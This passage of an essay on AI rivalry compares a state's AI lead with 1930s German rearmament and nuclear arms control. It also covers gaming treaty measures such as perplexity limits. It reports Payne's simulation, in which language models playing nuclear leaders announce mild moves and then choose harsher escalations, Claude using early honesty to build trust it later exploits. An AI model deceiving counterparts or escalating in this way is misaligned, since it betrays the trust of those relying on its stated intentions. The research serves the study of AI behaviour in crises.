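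They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the Americans would abuse it. Reassurance would then only have to keep a rival's fear below the level at which it would attack. But a false assurance would also only have to do that. In 1933, Hitler needed France only to put off acting, not to trust him.

### The nuclear comparison and the alleged race

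Writers on AI rivalry usually compare it with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. The works stress that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do enormous harm. They also acknowledge large differences, since AI is software, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

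Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without a close fit, because it can supply concepts, widen the range of proposals or show what will fail. Her main warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The offer may well have been sincere, but the United States was ahead and had written the terms. An American promise of restraint over AI could meet the same response.

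Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in racing: a state might lose the race, racing might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. They think a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be hard to carry out, but point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

They also doubt that China is trying to win such a race, citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's calm public statements are weak evidence, since a government planning to race in secret would make them too. Openness is better evidence, because a state seeking a secret lead would lose by sharing its methods. Rendall and his co-authors do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms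 race. If they are right, Americans who assume China is racing may push it into doing so.

Rendall and his co-authors recommend that governments share research on AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing would also signal cooperative intentions. It would be worthwhile anyway, but it is a weak signal, because even an aggressor would lose if a rival's AI escaped control and so would have its own reason to share.

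### Announced and chosen moves in simulated crises

Language models may one day help governments interpret each other's assurances. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three models would act in a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

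On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear move harsher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

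| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and chosen moves matched | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent signals as highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's announcements matched 84% of its milder moves, but 70% of its moves in the middle of the scale and 60% of those near the top were harsher than it had announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and using it later, much like the strategy recommended in Axelrod's model of surprise. But these percentages are grouped by the move Claude made, and an opponent needs to know how often a mild announcement preceded a harsh move. If harsh moves were rare, a mild announcement could still have been right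 most of the time.

GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise came after it truthfully announced its plans. In one game with a deadline, it had repeatedly announced more than it did. On turn 19 it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. Sadat's threats lost credibility in the same way before the October 1973 war.

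Claude's output also contained the usual lesson of Munich. When it played against itself, the reason it generated for a large nuclear escalation was that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This may only reflect the strategic writing in its training data.

The simulation provides little evidence about promises of peace. A model saw its opponent's announcement only after both had moved, so the announcement could not falsely reassure it during that turn. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so there were hardly any sincere peacemakers to compare with the deceivers. The instructions described one leader as cunning and unpredictable, though Payne found that each model's style persisted whichever side it played. The simulation included only 21 games, deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and newer models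 have since replaced all three models tested.

### Testing the fit

Neustadt and May's lists show how far a state with a growing lead in AI resembles Germany in the 1930s.

| | German rearmament | A national lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explanation | Equal rights, airliners, mail planes | Commerce, science, medicine |
| Visible to rivals | Factories, airfields, aircraft in service | Released models, large data centres |
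| Hidden from rivals | The real budget, training in the Soviet Union, Hitler's plans | Unreleased models, training methods, intended uses |
| Who does the work | The state and firms working to its orders | Mostly private companies |
| Evidence of aggressive intent | *Mein Kampf*, and later the secret orders | Nothing comparable |

The earlier cases most resemble AI in the motives for reassurance. An aggressive leader and a peaceful one would both want rivals to stay calm while their lead grew, and both could truthfully point to civilian uses. Outsiders would also struggle to keep count. British officials counted German aircraft fairly well in February 1934, but their figure was out of date within a year. Rendall and his co-authors write that AI "escapes easy counting" and consider present measurements of its abilities imprecise.

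A rival's capabilities are in some ways easier to observe now than they were in the 1930s. Companies sell access to their AI models, so a rival can test them, and satellites can photograph data centres. Inspectors could count chips, which few firms make. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

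According to Patell and Guest, inspection would therefore have to establish that the known systems are harmless and that no unknown ones exist. The second is harder. Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s could not visit the airfield at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, and a state could train a model on chips in another country. Even a complete count of chips would measure capability, not intent, and better training methods would let the same chips do more.

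The 1930s offer only suggestive evidence on the most important question, how likely a promise of restraint is to be false. No state has yet had a decisive lead in AI, so there are no kept or broken promises from which to estimate a base rate. The 1930s also have no parallel to the third danger that Rendall and his co-authors describe, in which disaster follows even though no government intended to attack.

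Any agreement to limit AI would also need something to measure, and a state could manipulate the measure. Suppose governments agreed to limit how well their models predict text. Developers measure this as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

A limit on predicting text would miss much of what makes a model capable. A state could stay within it and still make its model much better at carrying out tasks by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

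Germany gamed a simpler measure, ship tonnage, under the naval agreement of 1935. It declared the *Bismarck* to be a ship of 35,000 tons, when its real displacement was more than 41,000. An inspector with access to the ship could have found that the figure was false. But a state that gamed a perplexity limit while keeping to it would report a true figure, and an inspector who checked it would find nothing wrong.
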